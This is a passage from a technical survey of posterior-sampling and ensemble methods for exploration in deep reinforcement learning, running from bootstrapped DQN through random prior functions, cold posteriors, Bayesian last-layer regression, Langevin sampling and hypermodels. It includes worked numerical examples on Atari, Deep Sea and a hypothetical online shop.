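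Two other details make it hard to tell how much the heads contributed to exploration. During training, the agent also used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. In the evaluations, it chose actions by a majority vote of all ten heads, while DQN had only one Q-function. A vote can improve scores even if the agent explored no better than DQN.

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any reward. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN earned no reward in 200 million. However, the agent did not learn properly from this success, and its best evaluation score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human. The heads help the agent find a reward, but they don't help it learn to reach that reward again. Osband and colleagues suggested that replaying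 important transitions more often might help.

### Where the hard games stand now

Atari agents have since improved greatly. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 agent that succeeded in 57 games, using a controller that adjusted how the agent learned in each one. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, March 2026) reported average scores of 196,312 in Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 in Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards. The best earlier scores in its comparison were 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, by the search method Go-Explore, and about 16,211 in Pitfall!, by BYOL-Hindsight, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

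The method runs many copies of a game in parallel. When the player dies in one copy, the method resets that copy to the surviving state with the highest score or, in a tie, the greatest uncertainty. The agent then learns a policy from the best routes, starting near the end and working backwards. This requires a simulator that can restore earlier states, so the method would not work for a shop recommending products to real customers.

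Montezuma's Revenge is still difficult without such resets, but agents can now make progress in it. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent called Wayfarer on a single stream of play for 200 million frames per game. Its median score in Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, slightly above the human score. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, scored 2,524, and DQN and two of its successors scored 0. In Pitfall!, no agent in the comparison achieved a positive score.

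Wayfarer discovers skills that can take it to distant parts of a game, and it can follow one for several steps before choosing again. Like bootstrapped DQN, it can therefore stick to a course of action, but it doesn't sample a Q-function for each episode. In the detective game Private Eye, one of its skills led to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach.

### Learning from other members' data

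When ten ensemble members share a replay buffer, each controls a tenth of the episodes but trains on all of them. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that this can seriously harm the members' performance. They trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games and tested it both by majority vote and with one randomly chosen member in control. In most games, a single member did worse than an ordinary Double DQN agent that had seen the same amount of data.

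In most games where the voting agent beat Double DQN, its individual members performed significantly worse than Double DQN. Most of the benefit in those games therefore came from combining the members' decisions. This casts doubt on exploration as the main explanation for the 2016 results, which also relied on voting.

Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of learning from other policies' behaviour. Suppose one member overvalues an action. When it controls an episode, it takes that action, earns less than predicted, and adds the corrective data to the buffer. The other members may never take the action, so their episodes don't correct the error. PSRL's regret proof relies on the agent collecting data wherever its sampled model is overoptimistic. In an ensemble of ten, each member collects such data for its own estimates in only a tenth of the episodes.

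To test the explanation, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches from a shared buffer. One agent controlled 90 percent of the episodes and the other 10 percent. The agent with less control did much worse. The gap was about as large as the gap between Double DQN and the ensemble members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

Diverse exploration may still be useful. The members of the ten-network ensemble did better than the agent that controlled 10 percent of the episodes, although their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that the wider range of experience is probably valuable, but that the difficulty of learning from it hides the benefit.

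Several obvious remedies failed or had drawbacks in their tests:

- A larger replay buffer helped in some simulated robot tasks, but the problem largely remained in Atari.
- Drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes did not help.
- Switching members at every step did not help either, since each still generated only a tenth of the data.
- Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual members, but it also made their votes more alike, so voting helped less.

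The heads of the published 2016 agent shared convolutional layers, so their performance probably dropped less than that of the separate networks in most of these tests. When Lin and colleagues shared the same layers, individual members improved but the voting agent did not.

Their own remedy, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), keeps the networks separate but gives each one extra outputs that learn to predict the other members' Q-values. The agent never uses these outputs to choose actions. They train each network to recognize features that matter for the other members' behaviour, which makes it easier to learn from their data. CERL adds at most 5 percent more parameters. It improved both the individual members and the voting agent across the 55 games. In a simulated task with a humanoid robot, it reduced the difference in score between ensemble members and a single agent from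 about 3,000 points to about 500.

### Limiting diversity, or using ensembles for something else

Another remedy is to stop the members from drifting too far apart. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) studied robot simulations with 24,576 copies of the environment running at once. One leader policy learns from its own data and that of five followers. It gives more weight to follower actions that it would have been more likely to take itself. If the policies differ too much, a few actions get almost all the weight and the leader learns little from the rest.

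With an earlier method on a simulated robot hand, the weighted samples had an effective sample size of only about 2 percent of their actual number. Shitanda and colleagues penalized followers for moving away from the leader, which raised this figure to between 76 and 94 percent, depending on the strength of the penalty. In many tasks, the new method matched the earlier one's final performance in about half the steps. But in simple walking tasks, a method with less closely linked policies learned faster. All these tasks gave frequent rewards, so the results do not show how much diversity an agent needs when rewards are rare.

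Many other researchers use ensembles without letting each member control its own episodes. A table in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists several methods that take the mean or minimum of the members' Q-values, typically to make the estimates more reliable. The agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) averages 16 networks to choose its actions but still explores with epsilon-greedy. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses disagreement between members to decide which stored transitions to train on.

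*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five large networks, each with its own replay buffer, into one agent that acts on their average. On 26 Atari games chosen because they do not require advanced exploration, the agent scored 0.96 after 100,000 steps, where 1 is average human performance. A single network scored 0.84 with about an eighth of the computation, and one about as large as all five together scored 0.72. These gains from averaging support Lin and colleagues' point that an ensemble can raise scores without exploring better.

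An agent can also use one sampled Q-function per episode without an ensemble. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes a single network that the agent fits to randomly reweighted data and then freezes while acting. This removes the need for each ensemble member to learn from the episodes of nine others trained alongside it.

### Why masks made no difference

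Bootstrapped DQN is named after the bootstrap, but the agent that played the 49 games did not use it. When Osband and colleagues varied p in Atari, the agent performed about equally well at every value and always better than DQN. Smaller values also need more computation, because a head that trains on half of each batch needs twice as many batches. They therefore set p = 1, so all ten heads trained on the same data, and their differences began with their random starting weights.

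This was a surprise, since their heads had needed different data to give sensible uncertainty estimates in a small regression problem with noisy observations. They offered four possible explanations for Atari:

- Each head has its own target network, so small initial differences can grow during training.
- The games were deterministic, so there was no noise in the observed transitions for resampling to reveal.
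- Deep networks with different starting weights can generalize differently even when they agree on the data.
- DQN changes its policy so slowly that the heads would have had nearly the same experience even with p = 0.5.

Later work supports the noise explanation. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found that resampling helped when the ratio of noise to signal varied widely across inputs. When the ratio was the same everywhere and the members had well-tuned priors, resampling did not help significantly. The tests covered regression, classification and bandits, so they only indirectly explain the Atari result. But they suggest that masks could matter more in a shop, where some customers are much less predictable than others.

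Lin and colleagues found that masks reduced performance in the Atari games they tested. Masking gives each member less data and effectively smaller batches. It also makes the members more different, which can worsen the curse of diversity. The experiment could not separate these effects.

Ensemble members can start with identical weights if they train on different data. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) started several copies of one language model from identical weights and updated each separately on its own share of the data. A measure of the semantic diversity of their responses more than tripled early in training.

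Bootstrapped DQN with p = 1 has no such source of variety and depends on its starting weights instead. Osband and colleagues warned that this would not always work. For example, if the agent receives only zero rewards for a long time, all the heads may learn to predict zero, even for actions it has never tried. Nothing in the training would then make their predictions differ again, so the agent would have no reason to try those actions. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed giving each head an additional random network that stays fixed during training.

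## Random prior functions: keeping the ensemble diverse

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) attributed the collapse of an ensemble that sees only zero rewards to the lack of a prior. Resampling cannot prevent this collapse, because every resampled reward is also zero.

They illustrated it with a small regression problem. The inputs were eleven evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1, and the target was 5 for the last one and 0 for the rest. Networks with different random starting weights all fitted the data and agreed almost everywhere else. Bootstrapping made them disagree to the right of the data, since some resamples leave out the 5. They still agreed to the left, because the nearby targets were zero in every resample.

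### A fixed random network in every member

The remedy is to give each ensemble member k a second network, p, whose random weights never change. The member's Q-function is the sum

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + β · p(s, a)

where f is the trainable network and β sets the size of the prior. Training changes only f, but it is the sum that has to fit the data. Each member also uses its own sum to compute its targets. Otherwise the agent works like bootstrapped DQN with a mask that gives each new transition a 50 percent chance of entering each member's training data.

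For a simple example, suppose the states lie along a line, with one action in each. The agent has visited the states at 0 and 1 and earned nothing in either. Let the trainable part of each member be a straight line. Without a prior, the only line that fits both points is zero everywhere. With a prior, the result depends on the prior's shape:

| Fixed prior | Trained line | Sum | Value at 0 and 1 | Value at 3 |
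|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | −x | x² − x | 0 | 6 |
| −x² | x | x − x² | 0 | −6 |
| 2x + 1 | −2x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three members agree where there are data. The member with the prior x² predicts a value of 6 at position 3, so the agent heads there whenever it picks that member. If the agent finds nothing there, a neural network is flexible enough to fit the new point too, and the estimate falls. The prior 2x + 1 has no effect, because the trained line cancels it everywhere. A random prior is therefore useful only if fitting the visited states does not also cancel it in the unvisited ones.

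### Adding a function or pulling the weights

RLSVI also uses a random draw from the prior, but as a penalty that pulls the fitted weights towards the draw. An ensemble could copy this directly by pulling each member's weights θ towards their random initial values θ̃. It would then minimize

Σ (y − f_θ(x))² + c · |θ − θ̃|²

where y is a noisy target and c sets the strength of the pull. With an added prior function, the member instead minimizes

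Σ (y − f_θ̃(x) − f_θ(x))² + c · |θ|²

and predicts with the sum of the two functions. If f is linear, the sum of f_θ̃ and f_θ is just the linear function with weights θ̃ + θ. Writing θ̃ + θ as a single set of weights turns the second problem into the first. With suitable noise, both then give exact posterior samples, by the perturbed-regression identity behind RLSVI.

In a neural network, adding outputs is not the same as adding weights. For example, if a unit outputs θ · x when this is positive and 0 otherwise, then at x = 1, units with weights 2 and −1 output 2 and 0, which sum to 2. A single unit with the summed weight, 2 − 1 = 1, outputs 1.

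Osband and colleagues suggested two reasons why adding a prior function works better in deep networks. First, a network has far more weights than outputs. On a 60-by-60 Deep Sea grid, a network with 20 hidden units has over 72,000 weights but only two Q-values, so keeping the weights near their initial values may do little to control the Q-values, whereas a prior function acts on them directly. Second, the initial weights strongly affect how well a network trains, and weights that suit training may not also suit representing the prior. They offered these reasons as a hypothesis and did not test them separately.

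### Deep Sea, cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

The 2018 experiments used a version of Deep Sea in which the chest always holds treasure, so going right at every step earns 0.99. Osband and colleagues compared three ensembles of 20 members: one without a prior, one with pulled weights and one with added prior functions. They ran five seeds on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, for up to 500,000 episodes, and counted a grid as learned once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9. If that average covers all episodes so far, the threshold is lenient, because an agent passes after reaching the treasure in about one episode in eleven.

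All three ensembles did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only the one with prior functions could handle the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling N multiplied the number of episodes by about eight. Acting at random would take about 10¹⁸ episodes for N = 60. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* later reran the method with N = 20 and found that it took 5,210 episodes on average.

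Changing the strength of the pull on the weights barely helped the second ensemble. Osband and colleagues also tried a DQN agent with an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the true number of visits to a state. This agent did much worse than the ensemble with prior functions, whatever the size of the bonus.

Deep Sea has a finite number of states, so a tabular method could also solve it. The second test, cartpole swing-up, has continuous states. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent must swing it up by moving the cart back and forth. Moving the cart incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and nearly still, with the cart near the centre. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned any positive reward. DQN, the ensemble without priors, and D4PG, then a leading method for continuous control, all failed.

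The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, with several values of β. The ensemble members shared their convolutional layers to save computation. Osband and colleagues compared the ensemble with a strong DQN agent and concluded that the prior network could be critical to successful exploration. With only three runs for each value of β, this is weaker evidence than the Deep Sea results, but it shows that the method can matter when the agent sees only screen images.

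### What a random network assumes

Although a prior should express a belief, Osband and colleagues tuned β by grid search, choosing β = 10 for Deep Sea. In cartpole, agents with a small β soon settled on leaving the cart still, which earns no reward but avoids the penalty. Agents with a large β learned more slowly because training first had to cancel a larger random function.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* also found that the best scale depends on the problem. In its classification tests, prior functions hardly changed the accuracy of single predictions but clearly improved joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. Joint predictions matter for exploration because they capture how much a result for one camera would reveal about another. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the researchers chose the best of four scales between 1 and 30 for each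 problem. Even with tuning, random priors gave almost no benefit when a quarter of the images in half of the classes had wrong labels.

The shape of the random function matters as well as its size. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plotted ten Q-functions with random priors over a one-dimensional state space. The functions differed little, and most were close to straight lines through zero. The paper proposes training the priors to differ from one another before the agent starts to learn. But when they were trained only to differ, they reached very large values, so the training also needs to limit their size.

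Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found the same straightness in random networks built from rectified linear units, the usual choice. In a regression test with separate clusters of data, an ensemble with these priors lost its uncertainty between clusters, as a plain ensemble did. This resembles the prior 2x + 1 in the table. If the prior is nearly straight, a network that cancels it at both ends of a gap will probably cancel it in the middle too.

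Sums of cosine waves with random frequencies replaced the random networks as priors. A length scale sets how quickly the waves vary, and so how far an observation reduces uncertainty around it. These priors kept the ensemble members apart between the clusters of data. A length scale is also easier to relate to real knowledge than random weights are. For instance, a shop owner might know that products with similar prices tend to sell similarly. The method assumes that distance between inputs is meaningful, which is doubtful for raw images.

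A second problem arises because the prior also appears in the targets. Moving the fixed terms to one side shows that the trainable network learns as if each transition had paid

r + γ · p(s′, a′) − p(s, a)

where p now includes the factor β. Suppose γ = 1, the real reward is 0, and the prior is −1 for the current action and 3 for the next one. The network then has to learn from an apparent reward of 0 + 3 − (−1) = 4. It can in principle learn to cancel such false rewards, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that they made value estimates less stable. They instead used one network to learn from real rewards, another to cancel the prior in visited states, and a third to carry whatever remains of the prior back to earlier decisions.

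They compared the resulting agent, DEVOTE, with an ensemble that had random prior functions and sampled one member per episode. In tests without rewards, the sampling ensemble explored a maze well but gave little benefit in Deep Sea with N = 50 or for a simulated running robot. The Deep Sea result may partly reflect the test's length of only 10,000 episodes. If learning time grows with N³ from the 5,210 episodes measured at N = 20, learning at N = 50 would take about 81,000.

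Straight priors do little harm in Deep Sea because each state has a separate input, so almost any random network can distinguish new states from old ones. Good results there are therefore weak evidence that a prior will work with continuous inputs. The cartpole result is more relevant, but it covers only one task.

DEVOTE explored the maze and the robot's states more widely than the sampling ensemble, but it did so by adding the remaining uncertainty to its value estimates as a bonus, not by posterior sampling. Diaz-Bone and colleagues first spread both positive and negative remainders backwards, which preserves a distribution over value functions. Spreading only their absolute size, which makes the agent optimistic, gave better exploration in both tasks.

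*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also turns random functions into bonuses. Its ensemble learns value functions for random rewards. The simplest alternative is to train networks to predict fixed random functions and reward the agent where their errors are large. The paper argues that these errors probably shrink too quickly for deep exploration, because ordinary regression does not account for what lies several steps ahead.

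### A prior made of invented transitions

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* uses a prior whose assumptions are easier to interpret. Its agent, DP-DQN, trains a single network on a mix of real and invented transitions. In Deep Sea, an invented transition has a random state, action and next state, and a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These transitions serve the same purpose as the fixed random network because they give unvisited states a value when the real rewards are all zero.

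With N = 20, DP-DQN learned the grid in 602 episodes on average, compared with 5,210 for the ensemble with random prior functions. It took 5 seconds of computation, while the ensemble took 103. Without the invented transitions, DP-DQN did not find the reward in any of ten runs. This confirms the collapse that Osband and colleagues described, although DP-DQN used only one network and so had no variety from different starting weights.

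This prior relies on strong assumptions. The average invented reward is 0.5, while almost every real transition in Deep Sea has a reward of zero or slightly below. Much of the improvement may therefore come from optimism. The method also requires the highest possible reward and a way to generate valid states, which would be hard if the states were screen images.

An exact update would also soon make the prior irrelevant. The paper gives the prior a weight equal to three observations, so after 10,000 unrewarded transitions it would have about 0.03 percent of the total weight. To prevent this, DP-DQN weights each transition by how far it differs from the network's prediction, so thousands of expected zero rewards barely reduce the prior's weight. This keeps the agent exploring, but it departs from Bayes' rule, under which repeated zeros are evidence.

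### Cold posteriors

Other researchers put the prior on the network weights and try to sample from the resulting posterior. An accurate posterior should give good results if the prior and the noise assumptions were right, but Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found in *Priors Matter* that deep Q-learning agents do better with a posterior that is deliberately too narrow.

This is the cold posterior effect, which researchers had already observed in image classification. It involves raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, so T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged. For a normal distribution, the variance is multiplied by T, so T = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to about 32 percent of its original value. At T = 0 only the most probable set of weights remains, although separate training runs may still reach different solutions.

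van der Vaart and colleagues used an agent with ten sampled networks, one of which controlled its actions for several steps at a time. They tested it on four simplified Atari games, with 50 seeds per setting. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in Breakout, the game for which they had tuned the agent at T = 1. The most probable weights also beat posterior samples in Deep Sea, where one might expect an agent with too little uncertainty to fail.

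Van der Vaart and colleagues then looked for the assumption that was wrong. Most such agents use a normal prior for the weights. When they trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 tasks, the weights included more extreme values than a normal distribution would predict. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. Switching to a Laplace prior takes one line of code, and it significantly raised scores at T = 1 without further tuning.

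These agents also assume that the noise, meaning the difference between Q-values and their targets, is normally distributed. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in every environment. In the online shop, for instance, even the correct Q-value for suggesting the camera is always 4 above or 4 below its target, so the difference is never near zero, where a normal distribution peaks.

Correcting this assumption was harder than correcting the prior. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a separate error distribution for each game, using agents they had already trained. With both the prior and this error distribution learned, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, so the cold posterior effect disappeared there. But scores were much lower than with the learned prior alone, and in the fourth game, Asterix, the agent learned nothing. The fitted distributions had sharp peaks, which probably made training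 difficult, and errors early in training were much larger than the trained agents' errors used for fitting.

The study is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which van der Vaart (2026) identifies wrong priors and noise assumptions as the most notable problem still facing these methods.

### Learning a prior from other tasks

Osband and colleagues asked in 2018 whether an agent could learn its prior instead of using a random network. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart and colleagues partly answered this question. They collected weights from networks trained on other tasks and fitted a flexible distribution with only 11 parameters to each layer. They then used these distributions as the prior in the four Atari-style games, none of which had contributed weights. At T = 1, scores were higher than with the Laplace prior, and the cold posterior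 effect almost vanished in three of the games. At T = 0, the new prior made little difference.

This prior describes how large the weights of a trained network tend to be. It treats every weight in a layer as an independent draw, so it contains no information about which actions are likely to yield high reward.

Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, used earlier tasks to learn a prior over the Q-values themselves. They assumed that each task's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights for all tasks come from one unknown normal distribution. A shop's customers might fit this description, since they differ from one another but share many tastes. The agent works as follows:

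1. In the first few tasks, explore with RLSVI and a broad prior.
2. Estimate the weights for each finished task by least squares.
3. Use the average and spread of these weights as the prior for the next task.
4. Add a constant to the estimated variances, because a prior that is too narrow could make the agent ignore good options.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated customers who each received five recommendations per episode for 200 episodes. An agent without the learned prior had 32 percent more Bayesian regret than one with it. The agent with the learned prior even did slightly better than one given the true prior, a surprising result that they attributed partly to errors in their calculation of the true prior.

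They also proved that the extra regret from learning the prior eventually grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, so the average extra regret per task shrinks. If the agent must learn both the average and the spread, this guarantee starts after roughly H² · N² tasks, where H is the number of steps per episode and N is the number of episodes per task. With five steps and 200 episodes, that is about a million customers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The simulation showed a clear benefit with at most 200 customers.

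## Other approximate posteriors for deep networks

A good prior doesn't help if the agent computes the posterior badly. As van der Vaart and colleagues note, an agent explores too much if its posterior narrows too slowly and too little if it narrows too fast. Researchers can't compute exact posteriors over the weights of deep networks, so they have tried many approximations. Several of the best known fail on problems small enough to check by hand.

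### Two tests

In their 2018 paper on random prior functions, Osband and colleagues set out two basic requirements for an approximate posterior: it should narrow as data accumulate and pass uncertainty about later rewards back to earlier decisions.

Dropout is a training method that switches off each unit of a network at random with a fixed probability. To explore with it, an agent also switches off random units while acting and treats the resulting Q-values as a posterior sample. Osband and colleagues proved that the fitted dropout distribution stays the same if every observation in the data is duplicated any number of times, so, unlike a proper posterior, it need not narrow as data accumulate.

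Suppose a network estimates one number by adding the outputs of d identical units and keeps each unit with probability p. The standard deviation of its estimate is then

mean · √((1 − p)/(d · p))

The number of observations does not appear in the formula. With 20 units and p = ½, the standard deviation is always 22 percent of the mean. If two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and the network's average estimates are exactly right, the agent will still pull the worse arm about 28 percent of the time, forever, so its regret grows linearly. When the estimate is zero, the formula also gives no spread, even after a single observation, which is bad for tasks where rewards are rare.

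Later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data, but Osband and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee how quickly the distribution narrows.

The second test concerns variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simple family of distributions, usually independent normals for the weights, whose means and variances are adjusted to fit. In an example with two states, the first always leads to the second and gives no reward, so without discounting both have the same value. The agent's belief about the second state's value, Y, is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. Its belief about the first state's value, X, should be identical.

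Many variational agents instead draw X and Y independently and minimize the average squared difference. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − 4)² + σ² + 9

The minimum is at μ = 4 and σ = 0. The agent becomes certain about the first state, although it knows no more about that state than about the second. In the online shop, such an agent could be unsure about the lens and still treat the value of suggesting the camera as settled, so it would have no reason to suggest the camera to learn about the lens.

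The problem is that the two draws are independent. If each draw of X has to match its own draw of Y, the error is zero when σ = 3. Ensemble members meet this requirement because each one learns from its own targets. Osband and colleagues concede that the example may show little more than a poor choice of loss, since squared error is wrong for variational inference here, but most variational agents at the time used squared error.

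Even after tuning, dropout did not cope with large Deep Sea grids, and neither did NoisyNet, a variational-style method that learns how much noise to add to each weight. Passing both tests is also not enough, because a bootstrapped ensemble without priors passes them and still collapses when it sees only zero rewards.

### Distributional reinforcement learning measures something else

In distributional reinforcement learning, a deep agent learns a distribution for each Q-value instead of one number. The distribution describes the rewards themselves, including noise that no amount of data can remove, so it is not a posterior over the Q-value.

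Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the probability of heads after 10 heads and 10 tails has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is 0.01. A distributional agent that counts heads as 1 and tails as 0 learns to put half the probability on each outcome, and more flips don't change this.

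Now suppose the agent can choose between a bet on this coin and a certain reward of 0.9. An agent that samples from the distribution of outcomes draws a 1 for the coin half the time and takes the bet. Each bet earns 0.4 less on average than the certain reward, so the agent loses an average of 0.2 per choice even if it knows both options perfectly. This is the same mistake as comparing simulated results instead of success rates in a bandit.

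Distributional agents have nevertheless scored well on Atari. Osband and colleagues suggest that this may be because their training is more stable, or because learning many predictions at once helps.

### Bayesian regression on the last layer

The last layer of a deep Q-network is linear. The earlier layers turn the screen into a list of features φ(s), and the Q-value of action a is the weighted sum φ(s) · w_a. If the features were fixed, Bayesian linear regression, which RLSVI also uses, would give an exact formula for the posterior over the weights.

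Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, built an agent called BDQN on this idea. It trains the features as Double DQN does and periodically recomputes the posterior over the last layer from stored transitions. It regularly draws new weights for every action and acts greedily on them. The main extra computation is occasionally inverting a 512-by-512 matrix, which takes less than a second.

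BDQN scored higher than the paper's own Double DQN implementation in all 15 Atari games tested, with 5,520 against 990 in Amidar and 3,000 against 2,900 in Alien. Some of the difference arose because scores were recorded during training, while Double DQN was still taking random actions. In Pong, Double DQN scored 18.8 during training but 21, the same as BDQN, once the random actions had almost stopped. The paper also tested dropout, which did no better than random play. The 15 games did not include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, so the results are only weak evidence about deep exploration.

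*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* later tested BDQN on Deep Sea, with much less favourable results. On a grid with N = 20, BDQN did not find the reward in any of ten runs. Its regret after 10,000 episodes was about 9,959, no better than plain DQN's.

The paper's main explanation is that the features collapse. The variance of a Q-value is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the feature vector and Σ is the covariance of the last-layer weights. If the weights are independent with variance 1, features of (1, 2) give a variance of 5. But the earlier layers learn only from the data, and if all rewards so far are zero, they may map unvisited states to features near zero. Features of (0.01, 0.02) give a variance of 0.0005, so the agent is almost certain about the value of a state it has never seen. The features also keep changing during training, but the regression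 formula assumes they are fixed.

BDQN also has trouble with the second test. It computes its targets from the average weights instead of the sampled ones, so uncertainty about a later reward doesn't widen the posterior for earlier actions.

### Adding noise to gradient steps

Langevin Monte Carlo samples all the weights, not just the last layer. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a small step η downhill on a loss L. The Langevin version adds random noise to each step:

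w ← w − η · ∇L(w) + √(2η/β) · ε

Here ε is a fresh draw of standard normal noise, and β controls the strength of the noise. Under suitable conditions and with small enough steps, the weights keep changing and, in the long run, visit each value w with probability proportional to exp(−β · L(w)). If L is the squared error plus a penalty for the prior, and β matches the noise in the data, this distribution is the posterior.

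Take the example used for RLSVI, with a standard normal prior and three observations that sum to 1.5. The exact posterior has mean 0.375 and variance 0.25. The loss is the sum of (θ − y)² over the observations plus θ², and the right β is ½. With η = 0.01, each step becomes

θ ← 0.92 · θ + 0.03 + 0.2 · ε

In the long run, θ has a mean of 0.03/0.08 = 0.375 and a variance of 0.04/(1 − 0.92²) = 0.26. The mean is exact, and the small error in the variance shrinks with the step size. But each step keeps 92 percent of the previous value, so an agent needs dozens of steps between episodes to get a draw nearly independent of the last one.

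*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to value functions. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last time step. At each time step it takes noisy gradient steps, with targets computed from the Q-values it sampled for the following time step. Uncertainty about later time steps therefore carries over to earlier ones, as the second test requires. More data also make the loss steeper, which narrows the distribution.

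For linear MDPs with d features, they proved a worst-case regret bound of order

d^(3/2) · H^(3/2) · √T

where H is again the number of steps per episode. This is a factor of √(d · H) above the best possible rate. The basic theorem also allows at least a 12 percent chance that the bound fails. Keeping several samples and using the highest removes that limit.

The theorem requires many gradient steps when the data are uneven. With ten features, 500 episodes of 20 steps, and a thousand times more data about one combination of features than about another, it requires about 26,000 noisy steps per Q-function before each episode. In their experiments, Ishfaq and colleagues used four at a time on chains and one in Atari. Their deep agent, Adam LMCDQN, borrows from Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, because plain Langevin steps work poorly in deep networks.

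In tests on chains of 25 to 100 states, with 100,000 steps and 20 runs per length, Adam LMCDQN kept earning high returns as the chains grew longer, while the returns of bootstrapped DQN and NoisyNet dropped quickly. In eight Atari games that are hard to explore, it was competitive with seven other agents and clearly ahead in Gravitar and Venture.

It is less clear that accurate sampling explains these scores. In Qbert, changing β, which sets the width of the posterior, had little effect, while changing a setting borrowed from the optimizer had a large one. Qbert gives frequent rewards, though, so exploration may matter less there than in Venture. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) stresses that errors in approximate sampling can cause too much or too little exploration and so increase regret. Nobody knows how large those errors are when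 each update uses only one gradient step.

### One network with a random index

An ensemble of ten networks can represent only ten hypotheses. Hypermodels and epistemic neural networks replace the ensemble with a single system that takes a short random vector ξ, called the index, as input. In a hypermodel, a small network maps the index to the weights of the Q-network. An epistemic neural network takes the index as an extra input alongside the state. In both, each index gives a Q-function, so the agent samples a new Q-function by drawing a new index. Training perturbs the data differently for each index, much as it does for each ensemble member, but the indices share almost all the parameters.

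The length of the index limits the uncertainty the system can represent. In the simplest version, the weights are m + Aξ, where m is a list of average weights, A is a learned matrix and the index ξ is a list of M standard normal numbers. The covariance of the weights is then AAᵀ, so the weights can vary in at most M independent directions. For example, the shop might have three untried products and be unsure about each for unrelated reasons. If the index is a single number, that number determines the values of all three. Raising it might make all three look better, and the agent would then never draw a hypothesis in which only the second product is good.

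*Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) shows that, for an agent called HyperAgent, a longer index can bring the covariance closer to that of the true posterior, which helps deep exploration.

The paper also compared ways of drawing the index on Deep Sea. One version used the same index in every state and another drew a separate index for each state, both for choosing actions and for computing targets. The two performed almost identically, which is surprising because bootstrapped DQN failed on long chains when it changed heads at every step. Perhaps HyperAgent's targets carry enough optimism back to earlier states to keep its exploration consistent, as they do in PSQL. A version that searched for optimistic indices explored even more deeply.

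### Sampling a model from images

All these methods sample value functions. Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead sampled a model, as PSRL does, and scaled this approach up to Atari. Their agent, PSDRL, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it, to turn each 64-by-64 screen into 1,536 numbers called the latent state. A forward model predicts the next latent state and the reward for any action, and a third network predicts whether the episode has ended.

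The agent is uncertain only about the last layer of the forward model, where it uses Bayesian linear regression. Every 1,000 steps, or every 250 early in training, it does the following:

1. Train the three networks on stored sequences of play.
2. Recompute the posterior over the last layer from the replay buffer, which holds 100,000 transitions.
3. Draw one set of last-layer weights, which gives a sampled model.
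4. Train a value network on the rewards and next states that the sampled model predicts.

Until the next draw, the agent uses the sampled model to look one step ahead and takes the action with the highest predicted reward plus discounted value. Because it plans within one sampled model, its uncertainty about what happens later can change what it does now, without a separate rule for passing variance through the Bellman equation.

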